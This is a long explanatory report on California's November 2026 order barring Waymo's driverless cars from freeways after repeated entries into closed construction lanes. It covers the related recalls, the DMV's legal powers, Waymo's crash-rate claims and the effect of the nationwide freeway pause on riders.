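Neither recall clearly covers the traffic break on Interstate 280. Police were directing traffic, but the manual traffic control recall is about intersections, which freeways do not have. Officers in a traffic break also give instructions by how they drive, so software trained to follow hand signals might not recognize them.

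The closed-lane recall matches the traffic break more closely, because police had closed the lanes ahead and the break happened during the period of the eight events. However, Waymo described that defect as a car entering a closed lane and continuing to drive in it, while the car on Interstate 280 never got past the patrol cars. Rivers discusses the traffic break together with this recall but does not count it among the eight events. If neither recall covers the traffic break, Waymo has not committed in any NHTSA filing to correcting the behaviour in the video, although the DMV named that incident when it explained the ban.

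## California's order and Waymo's safety record

The DMV's order of 11 November bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. It restricts Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo needs the deployment permit to carry paying riders, and the testing permit lets it send cars out empty or with employees aboard. Because the DMV restricted both, Waymo cannot run driverless cars on freeways even without customers while it works on the problem.

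### What Waymo may still do

Waymo may still carry passengers on surface streets. It may also drive on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo said it was continuing those freeway tests, ABC News reported. The DMV restricted two permits, but not the separate California permit for testing with a driver.

The order also leaves in place Waymo's licence from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers, but that licence does not exempt Waymo from the order, because the DMV decides where the cars may drive.

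Some reports, including Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describe the ban as covering all California highways. "Highway" and "freeway" mean much the same in everyday speech, but not in California law. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a public road using the Vehicle Code's definition of a highway, which includes ordinary streets. A ban on highways in the legal sense would have ended Waymo's service in the state.

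### Six days without an announcement

Paoletto reported that the DMV disclosed the order in an email on Tuesday 17 November, six days after it took effect. Waymo issued a statement the same day.

The section of California's rules that covers restricting a deployment permit doesn't require the DMV to announce a restriction. Another section requires the manufacturer to notify the owners of its vehicles, but Waymo owns its robotaxis, so that notice would not reach passengers or road crews.

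### The legal basis

The DMV's authority comes from section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code, part of a 2012 state law on driverless cars. The DMV sets out the details in two sets of rules, Article 3.7 for testing and Article 3.8 for deployment. It announced new versions of both on 28 April 2026, about three weeks before seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. The press release, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists targeted restrictions among the department's enforcement tools, "including fleet size, location, speed and weather limits."

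It is unclear which section the California DMV invoked in November. The best match is section 228.22 of the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. It allows the DMV to restrict a deployment permit when a problem does not call for suspending or revoking it, and to act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The DMV can limit the number of cars, their operating hours or the conditions they may drive in, including the type of road. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. Section 227.46 of Article 3.7 gives it much the same powers over testing permits.

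The DMV could therefore have ordered a narrower ban. A ban on night driving might have removed much of the danger, because road crews often close lanes at night, but they also close lanes by day. The DMV could also have limited the ban to the Bay Area, where both incidents it named took place, but if cars in Los Angeles run the same software, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Waymo could try to use a flaw in the wording of section 228.22, which lets the DMV immediately restrict a deployment permit if the company's "autonomous vehicle testing" poses an imminent hazard. The rules treat testing and deployment as separate activities, and the drafters probably copied the phrase from the testing article. The flaw is unlikely to help Waymo much, because section 228.24 gives the DMV the same immediate power and refers to deployment.

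Once the DMV determines that testing poses an imminent hazard, section 227.48 requires it to suspend, revoke or restrict the testing permit immediately. The rules allow the same action for deployment permits but don't require it.

### What counts as an imminent hazard

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety." For both testing and deployment, Article 3.7 defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur or get worse unless the DMV restricts or stops operations before finishing its investigation.

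The DMV has to consider what might happen during an investigation, which could take weeks. It doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt, or that an injury is likely within hours. This may explain how it could call the hazard imminent six days after three cars drove into the construction zone near Burlingame.

The definition of "imminent hazard" is still open to interpretation. It requires only a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury "may" occur, and the rules give no percentage for that likelihood. The DMV decides whether a case meets the definition. Inside Global Tech, a legal site, points out that the DMV has wide discretion over permits and that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk," the standard for granting a deployment permit.

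### How a restriction differs from a suspension

A suspension would require Waymo to stop running the affected cars without a driver anywhere in the state until the DMV was satisfied with its corrections. A restriction would leave the permit in force but narrow what it allows.

Another company, Cruise, received a harsher penalty, losing both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The same penalty would have halted a large business for Waymo, which was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California as of September 2025, according to the committee.

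The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it suspends or revokes a deployment permit, and 15 days for a testing permit. It can skip the notice in several situations, including an imminent hazard.

Another is an open federal recall of the automated driving system, although any immediate suspension may cover only the recalled vehicles. This became relevant on 19 November, when Waymo filed its closed-lane recall without a finished remedy. If that recall covers the entire fleet, as Rivers believes, the DMV could probably suspend Waymo's whole driverless service in California, including on surface streets, where the defect does not arise. The DMV has shown no sign of planning this, but its power to do so gives Waymo a reason to cooperate.

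### Was an earlier DMV restriction already in place?

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents" in May, as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Groveman did not say who had imposed those restrictions, so his statement does not establish that the DMV had already restricted Waymo.

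Waymo probably imposed the May freeway restrictions itself. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and the company called that step voluntary. Potter writes that the DMV modified the deployment permit on 11 November by "adding a freeway operating restriction," which suggests that the permit had none before. If the DMV had restricted the permit in May, it would also have had to lift the restriction before freeway rides could return to California, but press reports credited their return to Waymo's new software.

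None of this rules out an earlier order. By May the DMV had the power to issue one, and it might have gone unnoticed, since the November order stayed out of the news for six days. Or Waymo and the DMV may have agreed informally that Waymo would withdraw from the freeways and the DMV would take no action. Groveman could fairly have called that a restriction.

If Waymo imposed the May restrictions itself, the DMV let the company handle the first group of entries and stepped in formally only after more entries occurred.

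### Whether Waymo can contest the order

Waymo can ask for a hearing. When a restriction on a deployment permit takes effect immediately, the company has five days from receiving the order to make the request under section 228.26. The DMV then has up to 21 days to hold the hearing, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to request a hearing. The public heard about the matter the next day. A hearing requested on 16 November would have to take place by 7 December. The testing permit seems to have a longer deadline of 60 days, though the drafters wrote that clause for refused applications.

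Two features of the procedure favour the DMV. Its director or one of its officers or employees conducts the hearing. The rules also limit the hearing to the listed grounds for acting against a permit, such as an imminent hazard. Waymo could present its overall crash record, but it would have to explain why that record makes a severe injury in a closed freeway lane unlikely.

The rules are less clear about what the hearing officer can decide. At a hearing on a suspension, the manufacturer must show why the suspension should not continue. The rules include no equivalent requirement for hearings on restrictions.

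It is unclear whether Waymo asked for a hearing. It said in its statement that it was working with the DMV "diligently and responsibly" to resume freeway operations, which suggests it was not preparing to contest the order. It may also expect to return to freeways sooner by correcting its software than by winning a legal challenge.

### The DMV's case

The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present." It mentioned the traffic break on Interstate 280 as a second incident, and Groveman told KQED that this incident contributed to the order, but the DMV cited only construction zones in its finding.

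The recurrence is the stronger part of the argument. After its cars entered closed lanes in May, Waymo suspended freeway rides until late July, filed a recall and updated its software, but more cars then drove into closed lanes. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Waymo didn't yet understand the problem well enough to judge when it was solved.

The DMV probably knew the details of the earlier cases. Its rules require manufacturers to send it a copy of any recall report on the day they file the report with NHTSA, so it should have had Waymo's list of 13 entries since June. If Waymo followed the same procedure in November, the DMV received that month's recall reports only after it had issued the order.

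The rules give the DMV other ways to learn about incidents quickly. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand video, locations and software version numbers after a credible report from the public, including one posted online. It has not disclosed which of these methods it used in November.

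The statement about workers is less specific. The DMV did not disclose how close the three cars near Burlingame came to anyone, how fast they were going or whether a crew was on foot at the time. Its wording could cover a car that drives 200 yards along an empty coned-off lane and leaves, or one that passes within a few feet of someone laying asphalt, which is much more dangerous.

Waymo's obligations under its permit also support the DMV's position. An applicant for a deployment permit must certify that its system can detect and respond to roadway situations as traffic law requires, except where departing from the law makes the occupants or other road users safer. That exception might briefly cover a car that steers between cones to avoid a truck, but it would be hard to apply to a car that keeps driving in the closed lane after the truck has gone.

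Waymo already had critics outside the state government. In August, Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, said that Waymo's robotaxis were "putting public safety at risk" (Teamsters, 2026). He was arguing for a lawsuit in which the union says the DMV adopted its driverless truck rules through a flawed process and must repeal them. His statement is weak evidence about Waymo's safety around closed freeway lanes, because driverless vehicles could replace the union's members and he spoke months before the November order. The lawsuit shows that the DMV also faces pressure from people who think it has been too lenient.

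### Waymo's reply

Waymo replied that the "construction zone encounters" on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. In the full statement printed by MyNewsLA, the company did not mention the traffic break on Interstate 280. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," according to Potter.

That description is hard to accept. Potter's article appeared on 18 November, and the next day Waymo filed the recall report listing 11 closed-lane events since the start of October. It had listed 13 in June. These events are very few compared with the number of trips Waymo's cars make, but some came in groups of three, five or seven on a single day, which is unusual for isolated incidents.

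The absence of collisions is evidence that the entries are not always dangerous. But it does not contradict the DMV's finding, because the definition of an imminent hazard concerns injuries that may still happen.

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. It says that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would over the same distance, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Potter adds that the company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

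### How to read the crash comparison

A comparison like this divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and measures the result against a rate for human drivers. The California Assembly Transportation Committee noted that companies with automated vehicles had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA over twelve months, but without the mileage, no one can tell whether that number is high or low.

The human crash rate is harder to measure because many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies must report even some minor ones. Researchers can estimate the missing crashes, but then the result depends partly on the estimate. Crashes with injuries are a better basis for comparison because drivers are more likely to report them.

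The human crash rate used for comparison also has to come from the same kind of road, because freeways generally have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets. Comparing Waymo's freeway miles with human driving on city streets would make its cars look safer than they are, while comparing its city miles with a human average that includes freeways would make them look less safe.

Before November 2025, Waymo's paying riders travelled only on surface streets, so human driving on the same streets was the right benchmark. The 82 percent figure covers a period ending in June 2026, which includes the roughly six months when some customers could take freeway rides before the May pause. Readers cannot tell from the headline figure whether Waymo counted those freeway miles or included freeways in its human benchmark.

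Freeway miles are probably a small part of the total. The Assembly committee reported that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California alone between 2023 and September 2025, all before public freeway rides began. Employees had used freeways earlier, but they are very unlikely to have covered as many miles as paying riders. The figure is therefore mainly evidence about city driving, and it ends three months before the first of the autumn entries.

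### Why both sides can be right

A low overall crash rate can hide poor performance in one setting if cars spend little time there. In this example, the 82 percent is Waymo's figure and the rest is invented. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over Waymo's miles, five of them on freeways:

| | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface streets | 95 | 13 | 86 percent |
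| Freeways | 5 | 5 | None |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 82 percent |

In this example, Waymo could be no safer than a human driver on the freeway and its overall figure would still be 82 percent. The figure would also be the same if its cars had ten freeway crashes, twice the human drivers' five, and eight crashes on surface streets. The same total is also consistent with a freeway record as good as Waymo's city record, so the example doesn't show that Waymo performs badly on freeways.

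The crash rate also leaves out near misses. A car that drove through a work zone without hitting anything added nothing to Waymo's crash count, however close it came to a worker, and its miles may have slightly lowered the crash rate.

Robotaxis share software, so they may all fail at the same arrangement of cones even if they handle intersections, cyclists and bad weather better than people do. A recurring failure of this kind affects the safety of the road crew on that stretch more than it affects the average safety record.

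Waymo can reasonably argue that some riders will switch to cars with human drivers during the pause. If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, this will make those riders and the people driving around them less safe. But road workers would be endangered when Waymo's cars enter closed lanes, and they didn't choose to take that risk. Most of the benefit of the freeway rides would go to passengers and other drivers.

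### What 24 entries without a crash can tell us

Waymo's two recalls list 24 closed-lane events, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, with no reported collision. That is too few events to show that entering closed lanes is safe.

Suppose that each entry has the same chance of a crash, *p*, and that one entry has no bearing on the next. The chance that all 24 end without a crash is then (1 − *p*)^24, which gives these results:

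| Chance of a crash per entry | Chance of 24 entries without a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 79 percent |
| 5 percent | 29 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent |
| 12 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.5 percent |

Twenty-four harmless entries would be very unlikely if the true crash risk were 20 percent per entry, but not unusual if it were 5 percent. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at the risk that would give the observed result a 5 percent chance of happening. If *p* is the crash risk per entry, solving (1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore rules out a risk above roughly one in eight per entry.

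This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. But if the entries continued at the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days, Waymo would have about 100 a year. A 1 percent risk of a crash per entry would then mean about one crash a year, and a 5 percent risk about five. The DMV's definition requires a severe injury, which not every crash would cause, but a crash at freeway speed in a lane where people are working easily could.

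The 12 percent limit is probably too low, because the entries weren't independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. If they all drove through the same gap in the cones while the crew was working half a mile further on, all seven were safe for the same reason, and we would learn little more from them than from one car. If the crew had been standing just beyond the gap, several of the cars might have been in danger.

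One way to allow for this is to count days instead of cars. The spring entries happened on three days. In the autumn, if Waymo counted each car as one event, three entries happened on 5 November, three on 9 November and the other five on at most five further days. That makes at most ten days in total. The same formula with 10 in place of 24 gives an upper limit of about 26 percent for the chance that a day with such entries includes a crash.

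Counting days probably overcorrects, because cars may enter closed lanes at different places and times on the same day. The five Phoenix entries on 19 April, for instance, may have involved more than one closed ramp. If so, the right limit is between 12 and 26 percent.

The list may also leave out some harmless entries, since Waymo could more easily overlook a car briefly entering an empty closed lane than a collision in a work zone. If so, more than 24 entries ended without a crash, and the risk per entry is lower than the list suggests. Entries would also be more frequent than Waymo's filings suggest, which would strengthen the DMV's point that they keep happening.

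## Why Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market

On Wednesday 11 November 2026, the day California's order took effect, Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all five markets that had them. A company spokesperson gave the date in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, but did not say how long the suspension would last. The order required Waymo to stop in California, but the company chose to stop in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, and it has explained that choice only briefly.

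### What stopped and what continued

Rides on surface streets continued everywhere. Waymo spokesperson Dana Gallagher put them at "over half a million trips each week," according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

Waymo described the freeway restriction in two slightly different ways on 17 November. It told the Associated Press that it had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides in all markets where we operate that service." Gallagher told TechCrunch that the company had restricted "freeway operations across our other operating markets." The second description is broader because it also covers driverless cars that are empty or carry only employees.

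The difference matters in Dallas, where Waymo had said in August that driverless freeway tests would soon begin. Dallas had no paying freeway riders, so the pause would affect those tests only if it covered freeway operations and not just commercial rides. It is unclear which description is accurate.

Waymo also said it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel," without naming any state. The tests have probably continued in California, though Waymo has not confirmed it. Waymo has a strong reason to keep testing in the Bay Area, where both incidents the DMV named took place. Inquisitr cites a Wired report that such tests may continue outside California, which could be taken to mean that they had stopped inside it, but the DMV's order covers only driverless cars.

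| Type of driving | California | Arizona, Florida and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides on freeways | The DMV bars them | Waymo stopped them |
| Driverless freeway trips without paying riders | The DMV bars them | Unclear |
| Freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel | Allowed, and probably continuing | Allowed, and probably continuing |
| Driverless rides on surface streets | Continuing | Continuing |

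### What California ordered and what Waymo chose

Some coverage did not clearly distinguish the order from Waymo's own decision. The headline of Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) is wrong because the DMV has no power over freeways in other states. The article itself correctly reports that Waymo complied in California and voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. But it also says the pause covered all 15 cities where Waymo operates, although only five markets had freeway rides.

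Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* correctly says that the ban applies only in California. It also says the traffic break on Interstate 280 was unrelated to the ban, but the DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the incident contributed to the order.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo "in turn" restricted freeway driving elsewhere, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

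Regulators outside California could still have influenced the decision. NHTSA has authority in all five markets, and officials in Arizona, Florida or Texas could have informally asked Waymo to stop. There is no sign that any of them did, and Waymo presented the wider pause as its own idea. A company has an interest in describing a pause as voluntary, but Waymo's account is consistent with the California DMV's lack of authority in other states.

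### Waymo's stated reasons

Waymo gave its main explanation on 17 November, when Gallagher told TechCrunch that the company had restricted freeway driving in its other markets "in alignment with our safety-first principles" and "to evaluate our performance." Waymo said the same day that it was working with the California DMV "and other state officials" to resume freeway operations. Potter quotes the company as saying it "took public feedback seriously" while it worked on fixes. That may refer to the video of the traffic break, which millions of people had watched by then.

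Waymo said it would "evaluate our performance" but did not disclose what it was measuring, how good the result would have to be or who would judge it. With no paying riders on the freeways, the company would have to rely on recordings of earlier drives, simulations and tests with specialists. It could have examined the recordings without stopping the rides, so the need for an evaluation doesn't fully explain the pause. Waymo must also have thought it possible that the evaluation would find a serious problem.

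Waymo did not say whether any of its cars had entered a closed freeway lane in Phoenix, Miami or Austin that autumn. If none had, the pause outside California was a precaution based on what the cars did in the Bay Area.

"Other state officials" more likely means other officials in California, such as the Highway Patrol, than officials in other states, because Waymo was talking about getting permission to resume and only California had taken that permission away. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Waymo was in contact with Arizona, Florida or Texas.

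During the first pause, in May, Waymo was updating its software to better handle construction zones and flooded roads and expected to resume soon, Butler reported. Waymo gave no such forecast in its November statements about the pause. It may have become more cautious after its summer software failed to keep cars out of closed lanes. The DMV also now controls the timing in California, so any date from Waymo would have been a guess.

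Waymo made its next statement on Friday 20 November, the day after it filed its two recalls. Claims Journal reported that Waymo said the recalls were meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes" and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. The Machine Record reported that Waymo called the recalls voluntary and described them as standard steps in its approach to safety.

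A "voluntary" recall is one that NHTSA did not order, but the law still requires manufacturers to report a safety defect once they determine that one exists. Neither outlet reports that Waymo connected the recall with the pause, though both actions concern cars in closed freeway lanes.

### Likely reasons that Waymo did not give

The following reasons are inferences from the dates and from the recall. Waymo has not confirmed any of them.

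The shared software is probably the most important reason. A car in Phoenix that runs the same software as a car in Burlingame is likely to misread the same arrangement of cones. Waymo's recall supports this because, according to Rivers, it covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo also knew that the problem extended beyond California, because the first six closed-lane entries of the spring had happened in Phoenix.

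To keep freeway rides safely in cities where its cars had a clean record, Waymo would have needed to know why the cars were entering closed lanes. Roadworks differ from place to place, as they did in the spring entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area, and software that fails at one arrangement may work at another. Waymo's remedy was still unfinished eight days after the pause began, which suggests that it did not yet know the cause or did not yet have software it trusted.

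The events of 9 November were probably also a major reason for the pause. They happened three days after a software change meant to prevent such events, so Waymo had reason to doubt both that change and its summer fix.

The timing suggests that the DMV's order triggered the pause, or at least determined its exact date. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. In November, it kept offering freeway rides for six days after the Burlingame incident and two days after the entries of 9 November, then stopped on the day of the order. Waymo may have been close to stopping anyway if its staff spent those two days establishing what had happened on the 9th, but it has not published a chronology of its November meetings like the one in its June filing.

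After California acted, continuing freeway rides elsewhere would also have become riskier for Waymo. If one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix on 15 November, the worker's lawyers could have pointed out that a state regulator had found Waymo's driverless freeway driving to be an imminent hazard four days earlier, and that the company had continued. The finding has no legal force in Arizona, but a jury might give it weight.

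In the same week as the California order, NHTSA announced an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that had kept passing stopped school buses, Claims Journal reported. Investigators wanted to know whether a software update from late 2025 had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. The closed-lane entries followed the same pattern of a recall, new software and further incidents. Waymo may have wanted to avoid adding to that pattern during the inquiry.

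Pausing nationwide also meant giving up fairly little additional business. In November 2025, about 71 percent of Waymo's cars in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin were in the two Californian markets, where the order had already ended freeway rides. These figures are a year old and leave out Miami, and the number of cars in a city is only a rough guide to its freeway rides. Even so, Waymo would probably have found it harder to pause voluntarily if most of its business had been outside California.

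### How the pause relates to the recall

*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) says the cars are staying off freeways because Waymo's filing contains no final fix. The pause is therefore an interim remedy, like the June recall's restriction on freeway driving.

The recall explains why the pause continued, but not why it began. Waymo stopped the rides on 11 November and filed the recall on 19 November. Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after determining that it exists. If Waymo met that deadline, it made the determination no earlier than 12 November, a day after the pause began. Its staff could already have been preparing a recall when the rides stopped, but the company had probably not yet decided on one.

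In the spring, Waymo also restricted freeway driving before reporting a recall, but the report came 24 days after the restriction, compared with eight days in November. In November, Waymo already had a description of a very similar defect to work from, and a regulator had made a public safety finding.

The recall made the pause outside California harder to end. On 11 November, Waymo was free to resume freeway rides in Phoenix, but since 19 November it would have to do so with cars that it has told NHTSA have an uncorrected defect on freeways. Hale's article is from a small technology site, but its main point agrees with Waymo's statement that the remedy was unfinished.

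### How the news came out

The order and the pause became public only on 17 November, when the *San Francisco Business Times* first reported the order, according to Inquisitr. Waymo issued its statements later that day. It is unclear whether Waymo would have announced the pause if the newspaper had not found out about the order.

Waymo's help page listed freeway routes as paused and advised customers to check their estimated drop-off times, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (18 November 2026). Waymo may have added the notice on the first day of the pause or only after the news broke.

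In May, some riders noticed within two days that freeway routes had disappeared from the app. Riders could have noticed the November change too, but Waymo had never guaranteed a freeway route, even to customers with access, so someone in Phoenix whose car stayed on city streets on 12 November might reasonably have thought traffic was the reason.

Waymo's silence also left a misleading impression of the risk. The video of the traffic break began to spread on 10 November, a day before the pause. For most of the following week, people watched it without any public announcement that Waymo had stopped carrying paying riders on those freeways. Announcing the pause could have reassured them, but Waymo would then have had to discuss the DMV's finding.

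The late disclosure led to errors in later reports. Anderson (2026) wrote in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* on 20 November that California had banned the cars "earlier this week," but the ban and the pause were both nine days old by then.

### Reactions outside California

It is unclear what Waymo told officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas, or when. The company probably did not need their permission to pause rides, because state rules of this kind govern whether a company may operate, and Waymo was choosing to operate less. After the first pause, Waymo said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators." The November statements that news outlets quoted include no similar claim.

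State transport officials had reason to want notice because their departments send crews to work in closed freeway lanes, and Arizona had already had six Waymo entries in April. If Waymo gave them no notice, they had to learn from the news that the company had doubts about how its cars behaved around such crews. Local officials in Austin were already concerned about Waymo cars that failed to stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal.

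The Phoenix television station FOX 10 was also late to report the pause. It published Weaver (2026), *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, on the evening of 18 November, a week after freeway rides had stopped in the city. The article's summary attributes the pause to two incidents and the response of California's regulators, and mentions no events in Arizona.

Investors had no public information to act on before 17 November. Their reaction is hard to judge from Alphabet's share price that week, because people cannot buy Waymo shares separately and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and other Google businesses.

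It is also unclear whether any competitor changed its plans. Anderson cites the pause and the slow spread of Tesla's robotaxi service as two signs of how hard it is to make such systems work reliably. Other companies that want to carry passengers on California freeways now know that the DMV will restrict a permit because cars entered closed lanes, even when nobody has been hurt. They may test more around roadworks or wait longer before offering freeway rides.

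## What riders lost

After 11 November, riders in the five freeway markets could still book a Waymo, but the car stayed on surface streets. This made no difference to a short ride across a neighbourhood, but it could double the time a long ride took. Hardly anyone published trip times from November, so most of the evidence comes from the first pause and the years before freeway rides began.

### How the app chooses a route

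The car plans its route before the trip starts. After a rider requests a car, the app shows the route to the pickup point in green and the route to the destination in blue, according to a Waymo help page. The route may change along the way if something unexpected happens on the road.

When freeway rides began in November 2025, Waymo said it would match riders with a freeway route if that was "meaningfully faster" than surface streets, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. It is unclear how many minutes the freeway route had to save. Riders also needed freeway access, which Waymo was extending gradually. Those still waiting were already travelling on surface streets, so the pause did not change their routes.

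LAist also reported that the app would notify riders before they confirmed a trip if the route did not use freeways. Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) quotes the message that riders saw during the November pause when they entered San Francisco International Airport (SFO) as their destination: "This trip will take longer. Your route doesn't use the freeway." Focal News is a small outlet and wrongly dates the DMV's order to 17 November, but anyone with the app could have checked the message.

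During the pause, Waymo's cars could usually reach a destination by surface streets, though the rider arrived later. In a few places no such route exists. For example, the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland carries Interstate 80, and no surface street crosses the water there. Waymo received state approval in August to expand into the East Bay, but its driverless cars could not carry riders there from San Francisco over the bridge during the pause.

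### What happened to fares

Waymo shows riders the price before they book. The price depends on the trip's distance and duration, demand, the number of cars nearby and charges such as airport fees, according to Waymo's *Trip pricing*. It stays the same if the car has to take an unexpected detour. This probably does not help riders during a pause, because a surface route planned before booking is not an unexpected detour.

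Waymo bases the price on "the most direct route," but does not say whether that can include a freeway the car is not allowed to use. If it can, the fare for a long trip may have stayed about the same. If Waymo priced the surface route instead, the extra time would have raised the fare, although a shorter distance could have offset some of that.

Fares for short city trips may have changed too. While a car spends an extra hour on a long trip, nobody else can use it, and fewer free cars nearby can mean higher prices and longer waits. But if many riders gave up on long trips, more cars would have been free. No published comparison from before and after 11 November shows whether fares changed.

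### Airport trips

Sources disagree on whether Waymo still took passengers to SFO. Barmann wrote on 17 November that Waymo "will not be available for airport trips," the second such interruption since its service from San Francisco to the airport began in January. A November 2025 TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Giving Rides On Freeways*, described freeways as essential for serving SFO.

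Waymo probably kept selling rides to SFO by a slower route, though that may have been little help to someone in a hurry to catch a flight. The app warned riders about a longer trip, and there would be little reason to do that if they could not book it. Surface streets also reach the airport from San Bruno and Millbrae, and Waymo said its service on surface streets was continuing. Barmann cites no statement from the airport or the company that SFO rides had stopped.

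Waymo can serve an airport without using freeways, as it has in other cities. It carried riders to and from Phoenix Sky Harbor for years before it opened freeway rides to the public. It has never offered freeway rides in Las Vegas, but it has offered pickups and dropoffs at Harry Reid International Airport, according to its announcements page.

Waymo added San Jose's airport to its service on the day freeway rides began, KQED reported, making it the company's second major airport after Sky Harbor. Riders in San Jose can reach the airport on city streets without losing much time. The pause mostly affected people coming from San Francisco and the northern peninsula, for whom the freeway had made the trip practical. There is no sign that Waymo stopped serving the airport during either pause.

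### The five markets

The first pause gives some idea of what riders saw in the app. Hawkins reported that on 21 May, estimates suddenly became much longer for trips that normally took a few minutes by freeway, though he gave no actual times. The increases were probably largest for trips mostly on freeways.

Before Waymo offered freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, trips across the peninsula took from 45 minutes to over an hour, according to *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026). They probably took about that long again during the November 2026 pause. Within San Francisco, one woman's first Waymo ride to work took an hour instead of her usual 20 to 30 minutes, according to InsideEVs' *‘Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes’*, though traffic may explain part of the delay.

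Delays were probably among the worst in Los Angeles, because the city is large and many of its long trips depend on freeways, but there are no published trip times from the November pause. Waymo's example of a freeway ride, from Downtown to Culver City, would have had to use surface streets.

In Phoenix, Waymo (2024) estimated that a trip from Sky Harbor to northern Scottsdale could be "50% faster" by freeway. If that means half the travel time, a 30-minute freeway trip would take 60 minutes on city streets. If it means one and a half times the speed, the trip would take 45 minutes. Waymo published the estimate while preparing to give its employees freeway rides, so it was a forecast of the benefit, not a measurement of what riders later lost.

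The best guide to what Miami riders lost is the March trip to Brickell that Butler described in the *Miami Herald*. It took more than twice as long as usual because the car stayed on city streets. Riders had the faster freeway route for about five weeks before the first pause.

Austin was the newest freeway market, so its riders had the least time to get used to the shorter trips. They book through Uber, and it is unclear whether Uber's app warned them that a Waymo would avoid the freeway. Without a warning, they would have had to work it out from the estimated arrival time.

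The first pause was harder on some riders outside the freeway markets, because Waymo stopped service completely in several cities at about the same time. Hawkins reported that it suspended rides in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooded roads. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* that it also paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe weather.

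The November pause did not change routes in the eight or ten markets, depending on the count, that had no freeway rides. These included Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver, where the Associated Press reported that Waymo offers rides on city streets.

### From San Francisco City Hall to San Jose airport

The trip from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport is about 45 miles on US 101, according to Police1's *Waymo expands routes to include highways in some cities* (2025). Without the freeway, a car would probably spend most of the trip on El Camino Real, which runs down the peninsula through town after town and has many traffic lights. For simplicity, the estimate below uses 45 miles for this route too.

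A 2025 race gives a rough guide to speeds with and without freeways. Before Waymo's public freeway rides began, a YouTuber sent a Waymo and a Tesla to the same destination, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, averaging 48 mph. The Waymo avoided freeways and took nearly 55 minutes, averaging 23 mph if its route was also about 21 miles.

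The time in minutes is the distance divided by the speed, multiplied by 60. The table uses the race speeds for ordinary traffic and assumed speeds for light and heavy traffic. All the speeds are averages for the whole trip, including the city streets at each end.

| Traffic | By freeway | By surface streets | Estimated extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 45 minutes at 60 mph | 96 minutes at 28 mph | 51 minutes |
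| Ordinary, using the race speeds | 56 minutes at 48 mph | 117 minutes at 23 mph | 61 minutes |
| Heavy | 77 minutes at 35 mph | 150 minutes at 18 mph | 73 minutes |

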